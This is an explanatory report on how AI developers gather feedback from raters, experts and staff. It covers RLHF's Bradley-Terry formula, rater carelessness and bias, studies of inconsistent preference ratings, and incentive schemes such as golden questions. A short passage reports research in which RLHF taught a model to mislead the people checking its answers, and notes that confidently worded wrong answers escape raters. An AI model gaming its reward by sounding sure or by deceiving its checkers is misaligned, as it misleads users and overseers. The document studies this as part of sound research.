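# Honest feedback to AI developers from human raters, domain experts and lab staff

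## What developers ask of people, and what an accurate answer requires

AI developers depend on people for information that no instrument records, such as which of two answers reads better, what a competent lawyer would check in a lease, or how much of a junior researcher's work a new model could do. Most of it comes from three groups. Raters, often called annotators or labellers in the literature, are paid to judge or compare a model's outputs. Domain experts, such as doctors, lawyers or store managers, have professional knowledge that the developer lacks. Lab staff are the developer's own employees.

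Developers use people's answers differently depending on who gives them. They use a rater's choice between two model responses to train a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict which responses people prefer and then scores the main model during training. A domain expert typically writes test questions and the criteria for marking them, so the model is judged in that field by the expert's idea of good work. Lab staff report how capable and how safe the model as a whole seems to them, and their reports reach the managers who decide whether to release it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used surveys of its staff as evidence in safety decisions.

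These routes differ in how much one bad answer matters. A careless click among tens of thousands of comparisons does little harm by itself, while a wrong estimate from one of a few engineers can shift a release decision. They also differ in what counts as accurate. A good enough measurement could show whether a staff member's estimate of how much faster a model makes the work is right. Other professionals can dispute an expert's marking criteria. A rater's preference has no correct answer to check it against, so the most a developer can ask is that the choice match the rater's own considered judgement under the instructions.

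### How comparisons train a model

The rater's route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the most mechanical of the three, and its mathematical form shows what a bad answer does. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. This works well for games, where the score is part of the rules, but nobody can write down a score for a helpful paragraph. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) got round this by asking contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They trained a model to learn a reward from those choices, then used the reward to train the system. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings.

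Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that no person had labelled. The reward model scored these answers, and training pushed the language model towards higher-scoring ones. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

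The quality of the comparisons starts to matter a great deal at that last step. Once the reward model replaces the raters, training can push the language model toward any kind of answer that scores well, including kinds no rater ever saw. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty limits the damage from those mistakes but doesn't correct them.

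The step from choices to rewards rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for answers A and B, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Christiano and colleagues compare it with the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. Turned round, the formula gives the reward gap that a given split of choices implies:

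r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If raters pick A 80 times in 100, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and if they split evenly it is zero. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding five points to both rewards would not change the predicted choices, so developers cannot tell from comparisons alone whether two answers are both good or both bad.

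The formula also doesn't capture why raters split. An 80 to 20 result may mean that four raters in five firmly prefer A, or that every rater wavers and picks A four times in five. Rawat points out that pooling many people's choices amounts to an implicit voting rule, which nobody chose as such. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers.

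Developers observe a rater's click on an interface, made under instructions and at a certain rate of pay, not the preference itself. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert lists what the single reward number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the design of the screen. He leaves open whether raters follow the written instructions or their own values. Outsiders can rarely check, because developers seldom publish those instructions, and OpenAI later took down the set it had released for its 2022 work.

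### Motivation, opportunity and ability

To give an accurate report, a person must want to be accurate (motivation), have the time, a channel and permission to report (opportunity), and know the answer (ability).

The scheme comes from research on job performance. Psychology and management researchers had long treated performance as ability multiplied by motivation, so that a gifted worker who makes no effort achieves nothing. Blumberg and Pringle (1982) argued in *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research* that this left out a third factor, the opportunity to perform, and that the omission explained why existing theory predicted individual performance so poorly. Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian (2008), in *How motivation, opportunity, and ability drive knowledge sharing*, used the three factors to study when employees share what they know with colleagues, a question much closer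 to honest feedback.

Siemsen and colleagues disagreed with the older literature about how the factors combine. In the older, multiplicative model, each factor strengthens the effect of the other two across the whole range, so the outcome behaves like M × O × A. Their "constraining-factor model" treats the weakest factor as a bottleneck, so the outcome behaves like min(M, O, A) and improving any other factor has no effect. The two models can be compared by scoring two people from 0 to 1 on each factor. One is a rater with middling scores on all three. The other is a keen doctor with a free afternoon, whom a developer asks about a disease far from the doctor's speciality.

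| | Motivation | Opportunity | Ability | Weakest factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Doctor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The rater scores higher under the bottleneck rule, and the doctor scores higher under the product rule. Suppose the developer pays the doctor more and the doctor's motivation rises to 1.0. The bottleneck score stays at 0.4, while the product rises only slightly, to 0.36. If the developer instead finds questions nearer to the doctor's field, and ability rises to 0.5, the bottleneck score becomes 0.5 and the product 0.41. Under both rules, the developer therefore gains more by working on ability first.

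The evidence does not settle which rule is right. Siemsen and colleagues found that the bottleneck model fitted their data on knowledge sharing better than the multiplicative model. In 2011, Reinholt, Pedersen and Foss found that the 705 consultancy employees they studied shared and acquired the most knowledge when a central position in the firm's network, motivation and ability were all high together, as the multiplicative model predicts. In *Teams and Project Performance* (2021), Dasí, Pedersen and colleagues compared the models on 285 projects at InterCement, a cement company based in Brazil. The multiplicative model fitted best overall, and clearly best on complex projects, where it explained 40% of the variation in financial gains. On simple projects the bottleneck model did about as well as the others, with ability as the bottleneck.

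A third possibility is that the factors simply add up. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 40 to 55 sets of data on ability and motivation, covering at least 8,500 people. The separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91% of the explained variance in job performance, and their interaction for only 9%. Vancouver, Carlson, Dhanani and Colton objected in 2021 that the two ought to interact and that the statistical test was a poor way to detect an interaction. Defenders of the finding replied the same year in *Assessing and interpreting interaction effects*.

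These findings may carry over only partly to feedback on AI, because the studies measured how much people produced or shared, and none measured whether what people shared was true. Dasí and colleagues, for instance, measured ability by the share of team members with a university degree and motivation by attendance at meetings. Low motivation is also harder to detect in a rater than in a worker whose output falls, because an unmotivated rater produces as many labels as anyone else and the labels look the same.

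For reports, the case for adding the factors up is weakest when one of them is close to zero. An engineer whose contract forbids speaking to a regulator will tell the regulator nothing, however knowledgeable and willing that engineer is. *Filling the Black-Box of HR* (2018) traces the framework back to this logic, in which ability, motivation and opportunity are each necessary and together sufficient. The bottleneck rule is probably the better guide when a factor is that low, but it may well be too strict in the middle of the range.

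### Four ways a report goes wrong

Distortion is any difference between a person's report and an accurate one, whether intended or not. It takes four main forms, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Carelessness is the most familiar cause of inaccurate answers. The rater could work out which answer is better but does not, perhaps because being paid per item rewards speed. Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors spent three to five seconds on an average pair of clips, allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is obviously better, whereas under the plain Bradley-Terry formula such mistakes would be almost impossible.

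Strategic misreporting takes more effort, because the person knows the accurate answer and gives another one for gain. Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated raters and concludes that feedback "is elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed". A rater who expects to be outvoted may exaggerate. The rating format sometimes weakens this tactic by accident. In early work on Claude, raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the reward model received only the direction of the preference. Raters gained nothing by exaggerating, but honest information about the strength of their preferences was lost too. Knowledge usually makes a rater more useful, but it also helps a rater who wants to mislead do so more convincingly.

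When an employee keeps a worry private for fear of losing their job, the silence is hard to notice because the record looks the same as if there were no worry. Milder versions occur in ordinary data collection. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out. That was sensible, but the model learned only from pairs that someone felt able to judge. Statisticians call this bias a selection effect, meaning that the cases in the data differ from those left out.

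The remaining form is sincere error, in which a person is willing and free to speak, and confident, but wrong. Fischhoff (1983), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, a chapter of a report for the US National Research Council, gives several reasons why this happens so often. People tend to be overconfident about what they know, and most attempts to correct this fail, apart from intensive training. Experts seemed to be overconfident within their own fields too, though Fischhoff thought the evidence for this was inconclusive.

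Experts may also have the relevant knowledge in a different form from the one a question requires. A sonar operator, for example, remembers individual detections, while the person asking wants a rate. Fischhoff suggests asking about individual cases before the overall figure, and warns that a question in an unfamiliar form can draw experts into a task outside their expertise. A doctor who can recognise a bad diagnosis at once but has never had to write marking criteria for a good one may have a similar problem.

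Some answers fall between carelessness and sincere error. Fischhoff notes that survey researchers have long known that people will offer opinions even on issues that do not exist, and that the people asking often cannot accept "no answer" because they need something to work with. Raters also choose between two answers when they have no preference, sometimes because the format leaves them little choice. Nathan Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that a scale with an even number of points rules out a tie, so even a motivated, capable rater who sees no difference must invent one.

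How long a distortion lasts depends on how soon someone runs into its consequences. Fischhoff contrasts air traffic control, where a misunderstanding may become obvious very quickly, with employment surveys, which had drawn biased answers and misdirected economic planning for years before anyone noticed. Preference data is closer to the employment surveys. In a typical contract Lambert describes, the vendor delivers weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Buyers expect to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. These checks catch labels that fail to help the model, but a batch that improves it on most tests while teaching it one bad habit could easily pass.

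### Random errors and one-sided errors

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much damage a given distortion does. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.39.

If 30% of the labels are coin tosses and the other 70% split 80 to 20 in favor of A, A's share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The developer sees a 71 to 29 split and infers a gap of ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90, about a third smaller than the 1.39 implied by 80 to 20.

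Now suppose every rater is attentive, but 20% always pick the longer answer, which is B. A gets votes only from the remaining 80%, for a total share of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the inferred gap falls to 0.58. On this pair, the habit resembles somewhat worse noise. The difference between the two appears when the true preference is closer.

| True split, shorter answer against longer | True reward gap | Gap with 30% random labels | Gap with 20% of raters always picking the longer answer |
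|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |

Random labels shrink the reward gap between two answers, but the better answer still gets the higher reward. The preference for length can reverse the order, because the reward model scores the longer answer higher whenever fewer than 62.5% of careful raters would choose the shorter one. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one gets a bonus of 0.41.

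Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty about the share a group of raters produces. With 100 labels on the 80 to 20 pair, the measured share for the group that includes raters who favour longer answers would typically land within about five points of 64%. With 10,000, it would land within half a point. It doesn't move towards 80% as labels are added, because each new label comes from the same mixture of people.

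Collecting more labels does not turn 71% back into 80% either, but random error is much easier to correct. A developer who knows that 30% of labels are random can subtract the 15 points that chance contributes and divide by 0.7, which gives exactly 80%. This estimate is less precise, so it takes about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the certainty that careful raters would have given. Even a wrong guess at the share of random labels can help. Using the 10% figure of Christiano and colleagues when the truth is 30% would raise the estimate from 71% to 73% and the inferred gap from 0.90 to 1.01.

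The same arithmetic would correct for length if the developer knew that length was the problem and how many raters it affected. Lambert reports that a taste for long answers or certain formatting is comparatively easy to detect and to reduce in training. Length, for example, can be measured by a program that counts words. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth, is harder to detect and reduce because it reflects something in the raters themselves that the labelling instructions seldom mention. Arithmetic also cannot determine whether a rater who likes longer answers is making a mistake or has a preference that the developer ought to respect.

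New raters are a better test than more labels from the original ones, provided that they differ in the relevant way. Ouyang and colleagues showed their model's answers to raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred them to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original group had. The check rules out that the model had merely learned the quirks of the original 40 raters, but it could not reveal a habit that both groups shared.

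## Raters who give an answer without holding a preference

Calculations of random and one-sided errors assume that a careful rater has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, who work in political science and computer science at the University of Southern California, question that assumption in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026). They criticize AI researchers for spending years refining how to combine ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences.

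In one dataset, a rater scored the same short exchange three times. A user typed "Hello", and the model greeted the user and offered to help. The rater gave the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. These scores probably don't reflect a real preference, but a developer who had collected only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

### From no opinion to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings by how much of a preference they reflect. At one end is the non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on many policy issues, many people's answers barely predicted their answers to the same questions months later. Later survey researchers found that people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the results change sharply once a questionnaire offers "don't know".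 Even sophisticated people give such answers when a question is new to them, as questions often are for raters.

Constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, fall in the middle. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate. John Zaller, another political scientist, explained such results by proposing that people hold a mixture of considerations and answer from the ones uppermost in their minds at the time. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The same person could reasonably see that reply as balanced one day and evasive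 the next.

Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and under different wordings, predict what the person chooses, and fit with the person's related views. Ghafouri and colleagues add a category for failures of the rating process itself, which they call measurement artifacts. In one case, the model merely repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored this response 1 and later 47, probably without reading it the second time.

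In the paper's notation, r(x, c) is a rater's answer to item x under conditions c, such as the time, the wording and the order of presentation. The rater's underlying preference, θ, can favour one answer, favour the other, or be absent. A developer usually sees one answer under one set of conditions, and the rater gives an answer whether or not they have a preference. The only way to find out whether they have one is to change the conditions and ask again.

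Asking raters the same question again doesn't reveal when they interpret it differently. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting will each answer consistently, and the developer will mistake their disagreement about the word for a disagreement about values.

### Two datasets, searched for contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and their scores for the replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people, recruited through the online study platform Prolific, to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

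In PRISM, the researchers looked for pairs of near-identical prompts that one rater had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136, about 20% of the pairs they compared, from 103 raters. In their appendix, they report a rate of about 55% using a broader count, so the prevalence depends heavily on which pairs one compares. In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled view.

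Those shares come from ratings selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are in general. The sorting is also partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. This helps explain why all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes.

Nobody in PluriHarms saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. They found seven such pairs and judged three of them to be the same request in different words.

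| Request, in two wordings | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating boron levels in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their minds a great deal about the app, but in both directions, so the averages barely moved. On the reactor, the wording shifted ratings in one direction and moved the average by 15 points. One person gave 100 to a version that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to a version that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. A simpler explanation for some of these raters is that they lacked the ability to judge because they did not know what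 boron does in a reactor.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was plainly worse than the other, and in 7.9% of the comparisons raters scored the two prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers acknowledge that this rater may have misread the scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think carelessness explains all of this, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters handled the clear-cut prompts sensibly. That rules out raters who clicked at random throughout, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary person was still concentrating at prompt 120.

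### Removing the inconsistent raters

To see what inconsistency does to the overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater a score. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores)

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores on a topic such as privacy were no more alike than a random selection of that rater's scores. Most raters had values below 1, and the inconsistent raters did not form a separate cluster. When the researchers split the group at the median, the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average.

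They then repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the consistent half of raters, and another 11 changed when they came only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the main text's figure seems to add up two separate comparisons. Only the first measures the effect of filtering, which is 11.3%.

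The 13-point gap between the two halves needs similar care, because dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only half as much, between six and seven points. PluriHarms is also unusually sensitive to changes in the panel, since Li and colleagues took 64% of its prompts from the three middle levels of severity, where a small change in the panel can change the result of the vote.

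A more serious problem is that the measure can favor raters who judge prompts by subject alone. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts on the same subject that ranged from benign to extreme. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts 15, 35, 50, 70 and 95, following their severity, and scores other subjects the same way. Another gives all five about 90 because the subject is self-harm, and gives low scores to everything about finance. The first rater's ratio will be near 1 and the second's far below it, so the second rater's preferences count as more valid, although the first was arguably reading more closely. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

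A filter based on this ratio therefore does not reveal why a rater scored high on it. The rater may have been careless, unsure or confused by the question, or may have been making fine distinctions. A developer might dismiss a careless rater, but an unclear question needs rewriting, and dismissing people over it loses good raters. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect of filtering on the resulting reward model as an open question.

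In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of Anthropic's preference comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, the models' accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice. But the gap between the rewards for better and worse answers shrank as more labels were reversed, halving at about 16% in a small model and 33% in a larger one.

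Random labels also introduced some bias. As the labels approached pure noise, the correlation between the smaller model's rewards and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, the small reward model's favoured answer changed in 40% of test cases, against 23% when Wu reversed the easiest 30%. Raters are most likely to have no preference on the hardest pairs, but a rater with no preference gets such a pair wrong only half the time, so Wu's test is harsher than real life.

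### Confident wording and missed errors

The style of an answer can also give raters a definite view. To measure this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. One group of raters marked errors in the answers and another scored their overall quality. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

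| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and raters found the fewest in them. The raters' figure for errors was more than half the researchers' figure in cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In an earlier round of the same study, raters marked down answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. Checking every claim takes far more effort than noticing that an answer is off topic.

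The researchers acknowledged that their own labels are an imperfect standard, and the models are long out of date. The finding matters for training because raters also gave assertive answers higher marks for quality (a correlation of 0.68), so training on those marks would reward a model for sounding sure of itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that a model became no better at answering questions after RLHF, but people who checked its answers made mistakes 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9%. On programming tasks, the checkers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

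More recent work suggests that the weakness persists, though it mostly concerns related questions. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question or look it up. In all five languages, people relied heavily on confidently worded answers. About 15% of the answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong. These people were acting as users, who have less reason to check than paid raters do. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) comes closer to a rater's job. People rated how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, and their ratings shifted when they read an AI-written argument for or against an answer.

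Raters don't cause every such bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored jargon and vague statements more than people did, but favored answers that agree with the user about as much as people did.

### Asking twice, and other remedies

The cheapest remedy Ghafouri and colleagues propose is to repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's questions at least 20 items later, preferably in another session. Unlike golden questions, repeated questions don't need a known answer. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

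The suggested 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to catch only the worst cases. If a developer dismissed anyone who gave the same answer on fewer than 14 of 20 repeated comparisons, it would keep about 6% of raters who toss a coin every time and dismiss about 9% of raters who would match their own answers 80% of the time in the long run.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether raters would make the same choice twice. The raters compared answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, so they had more of a stake than most. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

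Asking raters the same question again can show that a label is unreliable, but it rarely shows whether the rater had a preference. If raters choose between two answers and match their earlier choice 68% of the time, there are at least two possible explanations. They could have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. They could also have a preference on every pair but follow it only 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A third rating does not help, because both explanations predict three identical answers on 52% of pairs. For four identical answers, the predictions are 44% and 41%, and telling those apart would take a great many repeats.

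After this trial, the researchers dropped every judgement except the "much better" ones when building their reward model. That left 291 of 821.

Another remedy is to let raters decline to choose. Raters in the same study could answer "about the same", and did so for 148 of the 821 judgements (18%). A forced choice would have turned each of those into a vote for one answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also want an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button that raters can press without penalty. For a reward model, "about the same" is evidence that the reward gap is near zero, while "cannot judge" provides no evidence about the gap.

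To make the wording clearer, they advise replacing "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate or complete, and asking only whether a greeting is acceptable. The drawback is that a checklist makes raters more alike partly by influencing what they care about. Hosking and colleagues found that when raters worked through a list of errors first, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list.

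Asking raters to explain their choices may not help developers much, because a fluent reason is weak evidence that the rater held the preference it defends. In Wu's other experiment, fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Raters objected only 9% of the time. One had chosen a sound account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the muddled alternative as specific and accurate. Some raters had noticed the swap without objecting, since nine people who never objected described it afterwards.

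### Disagreement that is real

People disagree about harm because they have different values and experiences, so a developer who filters out awkward ratings may be removing a point of view. Li and colleagues therefore treated disagreement as information when they built PluriHarms. Raters who had encountered more abuse online, or who used social media more often, gave higher harm scores, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Models also predicted individual ratings better when they took account of who the rater was.

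These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when Li and colleagues included interactions between the traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the remaining disagreement could be noise, or could reflect differences that questionnaires about age, politics and moral values don't detect.

People can also be consistent in their own judgements while disagreeing with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Yet they agreed only weakly with one another about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Allowing a one-point change is lenient on a five-point scale, and the raters were judging similarity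 rather than stating a preference, but their disagreement does not look random.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so their filter would probably not exclude any one group. It could still underrepresent permissive views, because the inconsistent half of the raters was also the more permissive half. Without them, the ratings would lean towards judging requests harmful.

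Repeating questions is a fairer test than that filter or the common practice of discarding items on which raters disagree. Someone who scores a prompt 20 when everyone else says 80, and scores it 20 again two weeks later, would pass a repeat test but be marked as a bad rater in a check against the majority.

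## Paying raters a bonus for passing hidden checks

Asking raters the same question more than once reveals which raters are unreliable after they have done the work. A company can also try to prevent careless work by paying more for careful work, but it cannot see how carefully a rater chose each answer.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the AI company) cannot observe the effort of its agent (the rater), so it has to tie pay to something it can observe. Two papers from overlapping teams at Imperial College London, the University of Sydney and Meta analyze preference comparisons this way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer that a company mixes into ordinary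 work.

### The company's offer and the rater's response

The model describes a rater's quality by a number between 0 and 1, written η (eta), which is the share of comparisons the rater judges with full attention. On the rest, the rater in effect tosses a coin. If a share p of careful people would choose answer A, then

P(rater chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

The earlier example of 30% random labels is the case η = 0.7.

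The company first announces a base payment, a bonus and the test for earning the bonus. The rater then either turns the offer down for better work elsewhere or accepts it and chooses η, weighing the expected pay against the effort. Finally, the company inspects n of the rater's labels, runs the test and pays the bonus if the rater passes.

The company may not want perfect care. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that better data is worth more to the company, but that each improvement adds less value than the one before, while each extra bit of attention is at least as hard for the rater as the last. In one of their simulated examples the ideal quality is about 0.94, because raising it to 1 would cost more than the better data is worth.

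They measure every contract against an ideal in which the company can see η directly. Real contracts fall short of this because raters dislike risk. A careful rater can fail the test through bad luck, so the company has to pay more on average than it would if the payment were guaranteed. Inspecting more labels reduces the role of luck. As the number of inspected labels n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and to 1/n under pay proportional to the share of checks passed. Going from 100 to 400 inspected labels would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its size at 100 with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates hold for large n, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 checks.

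### Why a careful rater can look like a guesser

A company that pays for labels on photographs can have an expert look at a sample. If the photo shows a cat and the label is "dog", the rater made a mistake. With preferences, two careful people can disagree, so a label that differs from the expert's may be perfectly sound. If the expert would choose A with probability q, the model gives

P(rater agrees with expert) = 1/2 + 2η × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

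When careful opinion is evenly split, p is 1/2, the last part of the formula is zero, and every rater agrees with the expert half the time. The table compares a fully careful rater with a pure guesser, assuming the expert's choices follow the same probabilities as everyone else's.

| Careful people who choose A | Careful rater agrees with expert | Guesser agrees with expert | Checks needed to tell them apart, with a 5% risk of error each way |
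|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 68% | 50% | about 80 |
| 60% | 52% | 50% | about 6,800 |

Real raters are harder to sort, because few of them guess all the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many inspected labels it would take to separate fully attentive raters from those who are attentive 80% or 90% of the time. On three of their four datasets it took 100 to 500, even if the company knew the exact share of people who preferred each answer. The fourth needed far fewer because it consisted mostly of clear-cut pairs. The researchers estimated those shares partly from reward models and from scores by the AI model GPT-4, so the figures are rough. Still, if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would have to inspect a few hundred of them. With that much inspection, it could just as well have experts do the labelling, but their labels would need checking too.

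Companies cannot easily judge raters by the finished model either. They learn how good the model is only after training. They also mix each rater's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated ones, so a drop in one benchmark could come from any of these sources.

Liu, Wang and colleagues prefer to show raters some pairs twice and reward them for consistency, so that disagreement between people doesn't affect the test. Their main simulations assume a fully attentive rater repeats the same choice 99% of the time, and they also tried values down to 90%. These assumptions are optimistic, given the 68% match when people re-judged ChatGPT's answers after three days. If careful raters are typically that inconsistent, repeats are no more informative than an expert's check on the 80 to 20 pairs in the table, where agreement is also 68%. A bonus for consistency would also reward anyone who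 follows a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

### Choosing golden questions

Golden questions avoid the problem of close calls because the company picks only questions with clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that nearly everyone who pays attention should agree on the answer to a golden question, and that the question should look like the rest of the work. If raters can recognise the checks, they can save their effort for those questions.

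To find such questions cheaply, the researchers used a reward model to pick the pairs it was most certain about. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most certain tenth. They suggest that human experts review the model's selection, and that a company use between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

The two criteria are in tension. On several of the datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most pairs are close calls, so a question with an obvious answer stands out a little. Obvious questions also need less attention, so a rater who skims can notice that one answer is abusive but miss the confidently worded factual error that the company most needs someone to catch. The model leaves this out because its raters are equally attentive to every question.

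To test the criteria, Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited 90 people on Prolific. Each judged which of two AI answers was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. Half got ordinary-looking golden questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both golden questions right.

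| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven questions, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that real golden questions are better at picking out good raters. The evidence for this is weak, because with 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by five points or more, and the observed difference is 4.1. The version with instructions also had a flawed question. It asked how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, and the added line told raters to select the answer that recommended posting negative comments, although the task was to choose the safer one. A person who compared the answers carefully but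 overlooked the line would have failed the question.

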